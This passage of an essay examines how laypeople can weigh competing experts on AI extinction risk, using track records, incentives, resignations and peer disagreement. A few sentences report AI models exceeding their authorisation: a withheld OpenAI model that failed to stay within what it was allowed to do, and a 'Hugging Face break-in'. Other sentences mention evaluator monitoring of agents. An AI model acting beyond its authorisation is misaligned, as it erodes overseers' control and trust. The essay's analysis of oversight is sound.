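
Garfinkel's third example is more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that would need little computing power, improve its own code and soon transform the world. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. AI has since depended on enormous quantities of chips and data, which counts against Yudkowsky on that point. It is still unclear whether AI will eventually improve itself explosively. Garfinkel also notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand,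 which now looks like a dead end.

Garfinkel also argues that Yudkowsky's early arguments for danger had too many gaps to justify a probability of around 50%, and that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the failures into account. He concludes that Yudkowsky has a mixed record and tends to express dramatic views too confidently.

Garfinkel acknowledges that he chose the examples because they were bad, and that a full review would look better. He defends the selection by arguing that Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. The list is a useful corrective for people who have heard only of the successes, but it doesn't show how often Yudkowsky is right. A critic could list five failures for someone who got 95 of 100 predictions right, and also for someone who got five of ten right.

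In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people who work on new problems should be expected to have mixed records. Judging people by their track records rewards those who keep quiet or repeat the common view, because they never make bold claims that could prove wrong. Yudkowsky saw the importance of AI risk long before most others, and many people concerned with it have since moved toward his views. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but proposed correcting for that instead of ignoring him.

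Ngo illustrated this with invented numbers. Say that Yudkowsky is 90% confident in the ideas behind a research project, and everyone else gives them 10%. Halve his 90% to allow for overconfidence, and give the resulting 45% about a third of the total weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

Someone deciding whether to fund the project would then think it about twice as promising as she would have if she had ignored him. Ngo considered a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in such decisions.

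Another AI researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that exact probabilities often matter much more than that. Preventing extinction by a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to destroy humanity, but in half of all cases if the risk from AI is 50%. Anyone dividing money between the two dangers would divide it very differently depending on which figure they used.

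Ngo and Garfinkel are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky's record of original ideas is a good reason to read his arguments, which Garfinkel agrees people should do, but not to adopt his probability estimate. Even Ngo would not take that estimate at face value. Garfinkel's advice is more useful for a layperson who sees the number in a debate.

### The sceptics' records

Sceptics' track records need the same scrutiny, starting with how hard their predictions were. Many famous forecasts about AI are easy to beat. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. It also marks as false a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Someone who knows nothing about AI can answer "not this year" to every such claim and will be right nearly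 every time, as the no-change algorithm was in FRI's tournament.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, publishes yearly predictions and reviews them. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) says that all seven of his core predictions for 2024 were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for OpenAI's o3. They included many models at about the level of GPT-4, no worthy GPT-5, a price war and little lasting advantage for any company.

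Those were good predictions at a time when many people expected a great leap. But the asterisk matters because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. According to Epoch AI's survey, o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, which is hard to call incremental. Marcus was right that the year would bring no GPT-5, but less clearly right that progress would be modest. He also graded his own predictions, as the AI Futures Project did.

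davegoldblatt (2026) made a much larger count, using Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and score them against what people knew by March 2026. More of the checkable claims proved right than wrong, and Marcus did best on specific technical criticisms. This is weak evidence, because the count relies on language models to identify and judge the claims, and a criticism repeated in 50 posts may count 50 times. The result suggests that Marcus is worth listening to on what current systems get wrong, but it is less informative about his forecasts.

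Some of his forecasts are admirably precise. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks listed in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage by the end of that year. This forecast includes a number and a date, and an opponent will check it. Both sides would be easier to judge if they made more forecasts like this.

LeCun made his best-known failed prediction in January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn this, however powerful it was. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His defenders can reply that a chatbot can answer correctly without understanding the physical world, but that makes his claim much harder to test.

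LeCun also got something important right. In a 2016 lecture he compared intelligence to a cake and said that most of it would consist of learning without human labels or rewards. Language models now get most of their knowledge this way, by predicting the next piece of text. Still, two memorable examples don't make a track record for LeCun, just as five failures don't make one for Yudkowsky. LeCun's claim that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence has no deadline, so it can't be scored yet.

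Anyone who grades predictions should also disclose their own leanings. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, does this in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* before examining another sceptic. He says he has never been strongly for or against AI progress, and that he had earlier found that well-known futurists such as Ray Kurzweil were generally wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning.

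### Cooke's classical model

Judging each person separately doesn't show how to turn several records into weights. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a method for this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), and analysts have used it to assess volcanoes, nuclear safety and many other risks. He called it the classical model because it scores experts with a classical statistical test.

Before the experts answer the question that matters, they answer perhaps 10 to 20 "seed questions" from the same field, to which the analyst already knows the answers but they don't. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, about one of 20 true answers should fall in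 the lowest range, nine in each of the middle two, and one in the highest.

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose stated ranges were right would, by luck alone, stray at least this far from the expected pattern. To find it, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*)

where N is the number of seed questions, *s* is the share of answers in each range and *p* is the expected share (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05). The analyst then looks the result up in a standard table, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, for information, is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow, since someone who says that a cost will be between $1 and $1 billion is safe but useless. The weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very poor calibration usually get none.

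The following example uses invented information scores.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2 | 0.00028 |

The overconfident expert gave much narrower ranges. She expected two of the 20 true answers to fall outside them, but ten did. Her weight is less than a two-thousandth of her colleague's, so the combined forecast is almost entirely his. Prizes, job titles and fame do not affect the weights.

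Statisticians disagree about how much weighting experts by performance improves on a simple average. Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage was much less clear on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke later set weights using some of the questions with known answers and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in most of the studies they examined.

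For capability claims about the next year or two, the method would be fairly easy to apply. Panels like FRI's already collect ranges, and benchmark scores and company revenues would make good seed questions. Extinction has no past cases with known answers to use as seed questions. An analyst could use questions about benchmarks instead, but the tournament found no relation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so there is no good reason to think the resulting weights would favour the people who are right about extinction.

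## Weighing incentives

People who cannot compare two speakers' past forecasts of extinction often compare the speakers' motives instead. Huang and his critics questioned each other's motives in September, and both may have been right. But people can have selfish reasons for saying something true, so we can't learn from either accusation whether AI is dangerous.

### How an incentive changes the likelihood ratio

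An incentive matters because it affects how likely someone is to make a statement if it is false. Suppose a laboratory gains when customers think its new model is dangerous, because they take danger as a sign of power. The laboratory might call the model dangerous 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so the laboratory's claim would raise a reader's probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to only 60%.

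Suppose an employee would lose a lot of money by saying the same thing. She might say it 50% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 10, which raises the reader's probability to about 91%. The employee is less likely than the laboratory to report a real danger, but her report is much better evidence because she would rarely report a danger that wasn't real. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any real laboratory.

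Silence, unlike a claim, is stronger evidence when it comes from a source with an incentive to speak. The laboratory in the example would keep quiet 10% of the time if the model were dangerous and 40% of the time if it were not, so its silence lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 20%. The employee's silence, which is likely in either case, lowers it only to about 34%.

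A speaker's motive can make a statement worthless as evidence, but it can hardly turn it into evidence for the opposite, because the speaker would have to make the claim more often when it was false than when it was true. Proving that a warning was purely self-serving therefore lowers its likelihood ratio to 1, and the reader should return to the view she held before hearing it.

Goldman thinks a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an unbiased expert over a biased one, though he notes that both often have something to gain. He also points out that interests can distort an expert's opinion even when she isn't lying. An expert witness whom defendants regularly hire needs to give strong testimony to be hired again, but she may sincerely believe all of it.

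### What funding does to medical research

The best measurements of such distortion come from medicine, where most trial reports name the trial's funder. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues examined economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Suppose that 38% of the drugs in both groups deserved an unfavourable conclusion, and that company-funded analysts never criticised a good drug. They must then have passed about 87% of the bad drugs to reach unfavourable conclusions only 5% of the time. A pass from them would be weak evidence that a drug is good, with a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15, while criticism would be close to conclusive. The real effect may be smaller, because companies may choose to fund analyses of drugs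 they already expect to do well.

One study of one kind of research proves little, but many others have found similar results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined 75 papers. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials compared in those papers at more than 8,000. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on whether a treatment worked 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. At the second ratio, if 60% of other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80% of sponsored ones would. The reviewers rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

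These ratios look much smaller than Friedberg's 38% against 5%, but part of the difference comes from whether one counts the unfavourable conclusions or the analyses that avoided them. By Friedberg's figures, 95% of company-funded analyses avoided an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 62% of the others, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio is much larger in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, which examines reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that no industry had sponsored. That ratio is about 17, but with only four sponsored reviews, the confidence interval runs from 2 to 127.

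Cochrane also found, more usefully for a layperson, that the usual checks for sloppy methods did not explain the bias. Sponsored studies were no worse than others on most of these checks, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). However, their conclusions matched their results less often. A careful-looking method therefore does not rule out a sponsor's influence, but comparing a study's conclusions with its results can reveal some of it.

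*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains how companies can influence research without misconduct. A company can support researchers whose questions suit it, and those researchers can do honest work. For example, the tobacco industry promoted research into the link between asbestos and lung cancer. The link is real and important, but the research also drew attention away from cigarettes.

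### Does the same happen in AI?

No one seems to have done the equivalent of the Cochrane review for AI by comparing the conclusions of company-funded and independent studies of the same risk. Gnewuch (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that papers with Big Tech funding are more influential and cite work from a narrower circle. That could spread a bias if there were one, but it doesn't show that these papers reach different conclusions from independent ones.

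The closest measurements concern test scores. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines models that turn text into numbers so that software can search and compare it. Their scores depend on the wording of their instructions. For most models, the reported score was above the median score the researchers got when they tried many reasonable wordings. If developers had picked their wording at random, this would have been true of only about half the models. The paper compares developers to a scientist who tries several analyses and reports the best one, and adds that a developer may do this without intending to mislead.

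*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a wider gap on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. The highest score a developer reported for its own model was 80.0%, while the best result in independent runs by the company Scale was about 59 to 61%. The two scores may come from different models or set-ups, so we can't treat the gap of about 20 points as exaggeration. Still, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes benchmarks as an important marketing tool, and a developer who can choose the set-up has an obvious incentive to choose one that raises its score.

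Interests can also go undisclosed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai, which future regulation might affect. These ties don't show that anything in the article is wrong, but a policymaker who took it for the opinion of 17 disinterested scientists would have given it too much weight as evidence.

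### Interests on every side

People who accuse an authority of bias usually mention only the motive that suits their case. The table lists some plausible reasons for each kind of authority to stress AI's power or danger, and some to play them down.

| Authority | Reasons to stress power or danger | Reasons to play them down |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Sales and investment, rules that smaller rivals can't afford, recruits who care about safety, protection against later lawsuits | Fear of strict rules, liability, public anger and nervous customers |
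| Chip makers | More powerful AI needs more chips | A slowdown would cut sales |
| Firms that favour open models | A powerful model attracts users | Governments may ban the release of dangerous models |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Donations, jobs and influence depend on the danger | False alarms cost credibility, and harsh criticism may cost access to laboratories |
| Academics | Students and grants follow a fashionable subject | Colleagues may think talk of extinction disreputable, and companies fund some research |
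| Professional sceptics | Warnings about present harms also find an audience | Their readers and reputation depend on doubt about AI's power |
| Governments | Fear justifies new powers and budgets | They want growth and a lead over rival countries |

Incentives also change over time. In December 2025, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics had dismissed work on existential risk as "very fringe". By then, another researcher was calling safety a "super, super hot topic", and applications to one training programme had grown about twentyfold in three years. An academic who warned of extinction in 2015 risked her reputation, but the same warning may now attract students. The older warning is therefore harder to attribute to ambition, although it was based on less evidence about AI.

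The US government is unusually open about its motive. Business Today quotes President Trump as saying he wants to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He would probably dismiss the warnings whether or not they were correct, so his dismissal is weak evidence that AI is safe. The same article quotes his adviser David Sacks, who argues that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to intervene. His argument is about who should act, and his motives don't affect whether it is a good one.

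Laboratories have strong interests on both sides, as Anthropic's behaviour shows. The company says it wants regulation to reduce the risks of AI. Yet Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under that draft, the government could halt a model's training only by persuading a court of an imminent risk, and each order would expire after 45 days. If Wiblin's reading is right, Anthropic's warnings harm its interests less than they seem to, because the company is also trying to limit the regulation they might bring about. Wiblin has an interest as well, since his article argues for more public pressure on AI companies.

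### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics argue that the warnings are marketing. A company that says its product might overpower humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. That claim appeals to investors and gets free press coverage, and it may frighten governments into passing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Since company leaders keep building the systems they say they fear, the critics conclude that the fear isn't sincere.

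Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the motives may be selfish but reject the conclusion. They propose a camp for people who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone. Their position follows the logic of the likelihood ratio. If the marketing argument is entirely right, the bosses' warnings have a ratio of 1, and the reader has to judge the danger from other evidence.

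The timing of the warnings is also evidence, though limited, that marketing doesn't explain most of them. According to Business Today, many investors sold shares after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development in September. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and few companies would try to attract buyers by frightening them at that point. The evidence is limited because neither company had listed its shares yet, so the prices that fell were those of other companies, and because a slowdown might suit laboratories that are already ahead.

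Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic began the September dispute, anticipated the accusation. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that he wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives tone down their language in public but express fear privately. If he is right, their public statements understate what they believe. He is our only source for the private conversations, although Hubinger supported his account of what his colleagues believe.

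Evidence that experts are sincere counts against the charge that they are lying, but they may still be biased. Worried people are more likely to seek jobs in AI safety, where they then work with other worried people. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders when it needs funding, and that laypeople can hardly detect this because the members all confirm one another's claims.

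It is harder to dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing when the companies may also have a reason to play down risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that a powerful industry facing regulation gains by denying risks and delaying action. A critic who calls every warning marketing and every reassurance lobbying can explain whatever a company says, so he can learn nothing from it. To make the accusation useful, he would have to say in advance which statements the company would avoid if it cared only about profit.

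A risk warning in a share prospectus, for example, is poor evidence of how serious a company thinks the risk is. Reuters reports in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, published by The Jerusalem Post, that Anthropic planned to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents so that investors cannot later complain that they weren't told. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted the warning even if they thought the risk was tiny.

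Marketing is a better explanation for boasts about what a model can do, but those boasts can often be tested, which removes the need to argue about motives. When Anthropic called Mythos Preview exceptionally good at hacking, it had an obvious reason to exaggerate. That reason mattered much less after the UK's AI Security Institute watched the model take over a practice network.

### Statements against interest

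A statement against interest is a claim that goes against the speaker's own interests. Coxon's resignation is the best-known recent example in AI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months short of the six that staff must stay before any of their shares vest. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said.

He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he keeps some financial interest in the industry. Those shares probably make his warning more costly to him, because he accused both companies and a slowdown could reduce OpenAI's value too. But his post had over 115 million views, and such attention can lead to influence and jobs. On balance he seems to have made a real sacrifice, though Mills doesn't say what the lost shares might have been worth.

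What Coxon gave up is good evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers like him would sincerely come to believe in the danger 60% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Then even proof of his sincerity would give a likelihood ratio of only 2. The ratio of 10 in the earlier example suits an employee who reports something she has seen, such as a failed safety test. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future.

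Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and added that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His admission that there was no plan deserves more weight than his estimate of the risk of extinction, because it embarrasses his employer and because, as head of alignment science, he is well placed to know whether there is one. Yet he may have risked little by saying so, since Amodei, the chief executive, told Coxon that he agreed with him much more than he disagreed.

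Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is often cited in the same way. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. But he was 75 and also said it was time to retire, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. The resignation is better seen as removing an incentive. Afterwards, he had no employer to protect or product to sell, so his warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing.

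Semafor describes Paul Christiano as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His warning in September of a possible loss of control in the very near term went against his own published views, and experts are usually reluctant to correct themselves in public. He gave the warning while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, where his work matters more if the danger is real. But he may have taken the job because he was worried, in which case it is no reason to discount his warning.

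Companies can also act against their interests. In late September OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than the one it had just released. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, identified it as GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Delaying a product costs money, and a company would seldom do it over an invented fault, so the decision is good evidence that the tests found a problem.

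OpenAI's decision to delay the model's release is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The company already had a new model on sale, so it had less to lose by waiting, and another incident like the Hugging Face break-in could have harmed it far more than a late release. News that a model is too powerful to sell is also good publicity. These reasons for delay would apply whether or not future systems could escape human control.

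The test applies equally to people who give reassurance. If Huang called for a slowdown, that would be far more informative than his prediction that there won't be one, because a slowdown would hurt his sales. Readers also have more reason to believe a safety organisation when it reports that a new model lacks an ability it had feared than when it raises an alarm.

### Why one resignation shows so little

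Even a costly statement loses much of its value when thousands of people could have made it. Suppose the laboratories together employ 5,000 people, and each has a 0.05% chance of resigning with a public warning during the year even if the danger is imaginary. Some may have misread the evidence, and others may be disappointed with their careers or simply exhausted. The probability that at least one of them does so is

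1 − (1 − 0.0005)^5000 ≈ 92%

If the danger is real and doubles each person's chance of resigning with a warning to 0.1%, the probability that somebody does so rises to about 99%. The likelihood ratio for "somebody resigned with a warning" is therefore 0.99 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.1. This is the ratio for newspaper readers, because newspapers report on whoever resigns. The ratio would be 2 for a reader who had picked one employee at random beforehand and then watched that person resign with a warning.

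The number of resignations is more informative. Under these assumptions, we would expect two or three if the danger is imaginary and five if it is real.

| Resignations with a warning in a year | Likelihood ratio for a real danger | Probability for a reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 8 | 21 | 95% |

If only one person resigned, that would be evidence against the danger, because we would have expected more resignations. The inputs are invented, and different ones would change how many resignations it would take to count as evidence for the danger. Whatever the inputs, a reader needs to know how many people resigned, how many could have, and how many would have resigned even if there were no danger.

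The number of departures seems to be growing. Business Today mentions Mrinank Sharma, a safety lead who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 for reasons similar to Coxon's. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said he was joining a "parade of former colleagues". OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that week. But nobody seems to have published the rate of such departures and compared it with earlier years or other industries.

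The table assumes that each person decides independently, which is plainly false here. thezvi calls Coxon the tipping point for what followed. If one famous resignation encourages seven others, their combined ratio should be much lower than 21, just as a guru's followers add little evidence to the guru's own word. On the other side, even very worried people may stay silent because they fear losing money or friends, or because they think they can do more good from inside.

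What each person is warning about also matters. According to thezvi, Robinson is not very worried about existential risk. He objects to how OpenAI handles more ordinary dangers, and he knew its safety reports better than almost anyone. His resignation is good evidence about OpenAI's safety culture, but he doesn't belong on a list of insiders who expect extinction.

### The Palisade interviews

In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former employees of the leading laboratories. Several said that AI might cause human extinction. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Participants also said that their fears were sincere and that laboratories celebrated the people who build new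 models more than those who urge caution.

If that last claim is right, the incentives inside a laboratory discourage staff from giving warnings, and those who give them anyway deserve more trust. When asked why he stays, Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. That reason is coherent, but a well-paid person who wanted to keep his job would also like to believe it.

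Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. By the time Smartmania reported on the project, Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. The videos show that some knowledgeable insiders are deeply worried, but not whether such people make up 5% of the staff or 50%, so averaging the participants' estimates would be misleading.

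The interviewer has an interest too. Palisade Research's *About Palisade* lists slowing "potentially dangerous research" among the organisation's aims, and Palisade writes in its notes on the interviews that it broadly agrees with Coxon. A campaigning group would have published worried interviews whether worry was common or rare, so their existence is little evidence of how common it is. The individual statements are more useful, because the participants gave their names and some still depend on a laboratory for their income.

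Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind responded to the question of marketing by encouraging viewers to be suspicious of her, because a laboratory pays her. This is good advice, but she doesn't say which way her salary might bias her. It might lead her to exaggerate the power of her employer's products or to understate their dangers. Her frankness makes her only a little more credible, because people lose almost nothing by admitting a conflict of interest, and doing so is a well-known way to win trust.

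### What to do when every expert has an interest

Phuong's viewers are in what the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, calls a *strategic expertise* context. One person knows much more than the other about a subject, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. Patients, car owners and voters are often in this position. Philosophers usually study simpler cases, such as asking a stranger for directions, where people can reasonably believe what they hear. Guerrero argues that this default trust fails when the expert has something to gain, so the listener needs some independent check.

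He treats expertise, sincerity and freedom from bias as separate questions, though people often confuse them. An expert may be insincere, and a sincere person may be unconsciously biased on the question in dispute. Hinton's Turing Award helps to establish his expertise but not his sincerity. Losing shares is some evidence of Coxon's sincerity, but it doesn't show expertise in forecasting.

Guerrero considers disclosure of interests necessary but far from sufficient. Nearly every expert has interests, including the desire for fame or influence, and listeners often know about them already. Everyone knew that Huang sells chips, for example, and being told again doesn't help them decide how much to discount his opinion.

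Guerrero thinks consensus can help, but only if the experts who agree have different incentives. Ten laboratory heads who ask for the same law may share an interest in it. Naam, who is sceptical of a sudden intelligence explosion, and a group that included senior laboratory staff both judged that AI self-improvement is not yet self-sustaining. Their agreement is more impressive because the laboratory staff could have promoted their companies more easily by claiming that it was.

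The best remedy is to make experts bear the consequences of their mistakes. Guerrero gives the example of the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000, who were in the air on one of its planes when the new year began. A forecaster who bets money on a benchmark score is in a similar position, as is a laboratory that must compensate people harmed by its models. This works only if outsiders can see whether the expert was right. Bets would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect if it happened. A badly chosen target also encourages cheating, as when executives commit fraud to raise the share price their pay depends on.

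### Evaluators who need the laboratories

Outside evaluators such as METR are supposed to provide the independent check that Guerrero wants, but METR can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. It investigated the Hugging Face break-in, together with Redwood Research, at OpenAI's invitation, and a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can invite a different one next time. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) describes a similar weakness in university research on natural language processing, which increasingly relies on companies for data and computing power.

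In another invented example, one evaluator has a guaranteed right of access, and the other depends on access it is afraid of losing.

| Evaluator | Reports danger if it is real | Reports danger if it is not | Ratio for danger when it warns | Ratio for safety when it reassures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
| Afraid of losing access | 50% | 5% | 10 | 1.9 |

The anxious evaluator's warnings are slightly stronger evidence than the secure one's, but its reassurances are much weaker evidence. A layperson who doesn't know how dependent an evaluator is can therefore take its criticism of a laboratory seriously and treat its approval with more caution. METR has given both criticism and approval, for instance in its mixed verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models. It also tested how well OpenAI monitors its own agents, and thezvi's *AI #192* summarised the result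 as "more work left to do". This is some evidence that METR is willing to annoy the companies it depends on.

Of the several safeguards that can make an evaluator's approval more credible, the easiest is to disclose who produced each result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labelling every published score as coming from the developer, an outsider or both together, and marking scores that only the developer has reported. These labels would show readers when a flattering score had no outside confirmation, but not whether an outside evaluator depended on the developer for access.

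Publication rights protect against laboratories blocking unfavourable reports. Without them, the public may see only the favourable ones, and even honest evaluators will seem to approve of everything. Because METR had the right to describe what Anthropic had redacted from its study, readers could tell how much they were taking on trust, although they still couldn't check the conclusion.

A third safeguard is to place outside evaluators inside the company. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators should see problems earlier than visitors who get a finished model for two weeks. But they may also come to share the outlook of the staff they work with, as auditors and war correspondents sometimes do, and a company that admits them voluntarily can also remove them.

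A law could remove that threat by giving evaluators a right of access. Anthropic's draft bill, as Wiblin describes it, would instead prevent American states from requiring independent evaluations.

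## Combining the evidence and deciding whether the question is settled

Two equally skilled evaluators could examine the same AI model and reach opposite conclusions, even if a law guaranteed them access to it. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers*, meaning that someone who had not yet heard their answers would think them equally likely to be wrong. The debate about how peers should respond to disagreement also helps a layperson who has checked claims, skills, records and interests and still finds two authorities credible.

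### Splitting the difference

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) imagines friends who agree to split a restaurant bill equally. One works out in her head that each owes $43, while another, who has always been just as good at such sums, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident in $43 and take the other's figure about as seriously as her own.

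Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Beforehand, the woman would have said that if the two answers differed, she was as likely to be at fault as her friend. She learns nothing new about that from seeing the answers. She can't argue that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43, since that assumes the sum they disagree about. When peers disagree about a probability, people usually take the rule to mean averaging their estimates, so that 80% and 20% both become 50%.

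Thomas Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that splitting the difference leaves out the evidence the peers began with. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one peer misreads it as 70% and the other as 90%. Splitting the difference takes them both to 80%, which the evidence never supported. On Kelly's total evidence view, they should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that a capable person read it differently. Someone who read it correctly should therefore move less than someone who misread it, but both will think they read it correctly.

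A layperson who can't evaluate any of the evidence has only the opinions to go on, so the two theories have much the same implications for her. If she can check part of the case herself, she can count that part too under Kelly's view.

In November 2023 Hinton in effect accused Yann LeCun of breaking Elga's rule. He wrote that LeCun "thinks the risk of AI taking over is miniscule" and must therefore be giving great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of equally qualified experts. Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* reports that each man said the other was wrong. In VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, LeCun says that some worried technology leaders are sincere but mistaken, partly because they expect superhuman AI to arrive soon and to have all the characteristics of current language models.

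Christensen would not accept that as a reason to discount them. A reason for trusting a peer less has to come from outside the dispute, such as the friend having drunk a bottle of wine before adding up the bill. Whether future AI will resemble language models is part of what Hinton and LeCun disagree about.

Elga gives people more room to keep their views when others disagree. He points out that opponents in the abortion debate also disagree about many related questions, so each already had reason to think the other more likely to be wrong, and they were never peers in his sense. Hinton and LeCun likewise disagree about how far language models understand what they write. But a layperson with no settled view on the related questions can't use those disagreements to discount either man. She has to give the two similar weight unless she has another reason to favour one.

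Hinton seems to take his own advice, at least in part, since his usual range of 10 to 20% is far below his independent estimate. Someone whose own estimate was 50%, and who averaged it with the near-zero estimates of two equally respected colleagues, would arrive at about 17%. Hinton probably didn't calculate his range this way, since he calls it more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

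LeCun has cited other experts too. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* reproduces a Facebook discussion in which he said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton gave any significant probability to AI killing us. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a pause and had written about the danger to civilisation. LeCun was treating their opinions as evidence when he believed they agreed with him. Under the equal weight view, he should have become more worried when he learned that they disagreed.

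### Letting one authority decide

Some philosophers think splitting the difference gives a layperson's own opinion too much weight when the other person is an expert. Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's word should *pre-empt* a listener's own reasons. The listener still has her reasons but stops counting them, much as a driver stops at a red light without considering how late she is.

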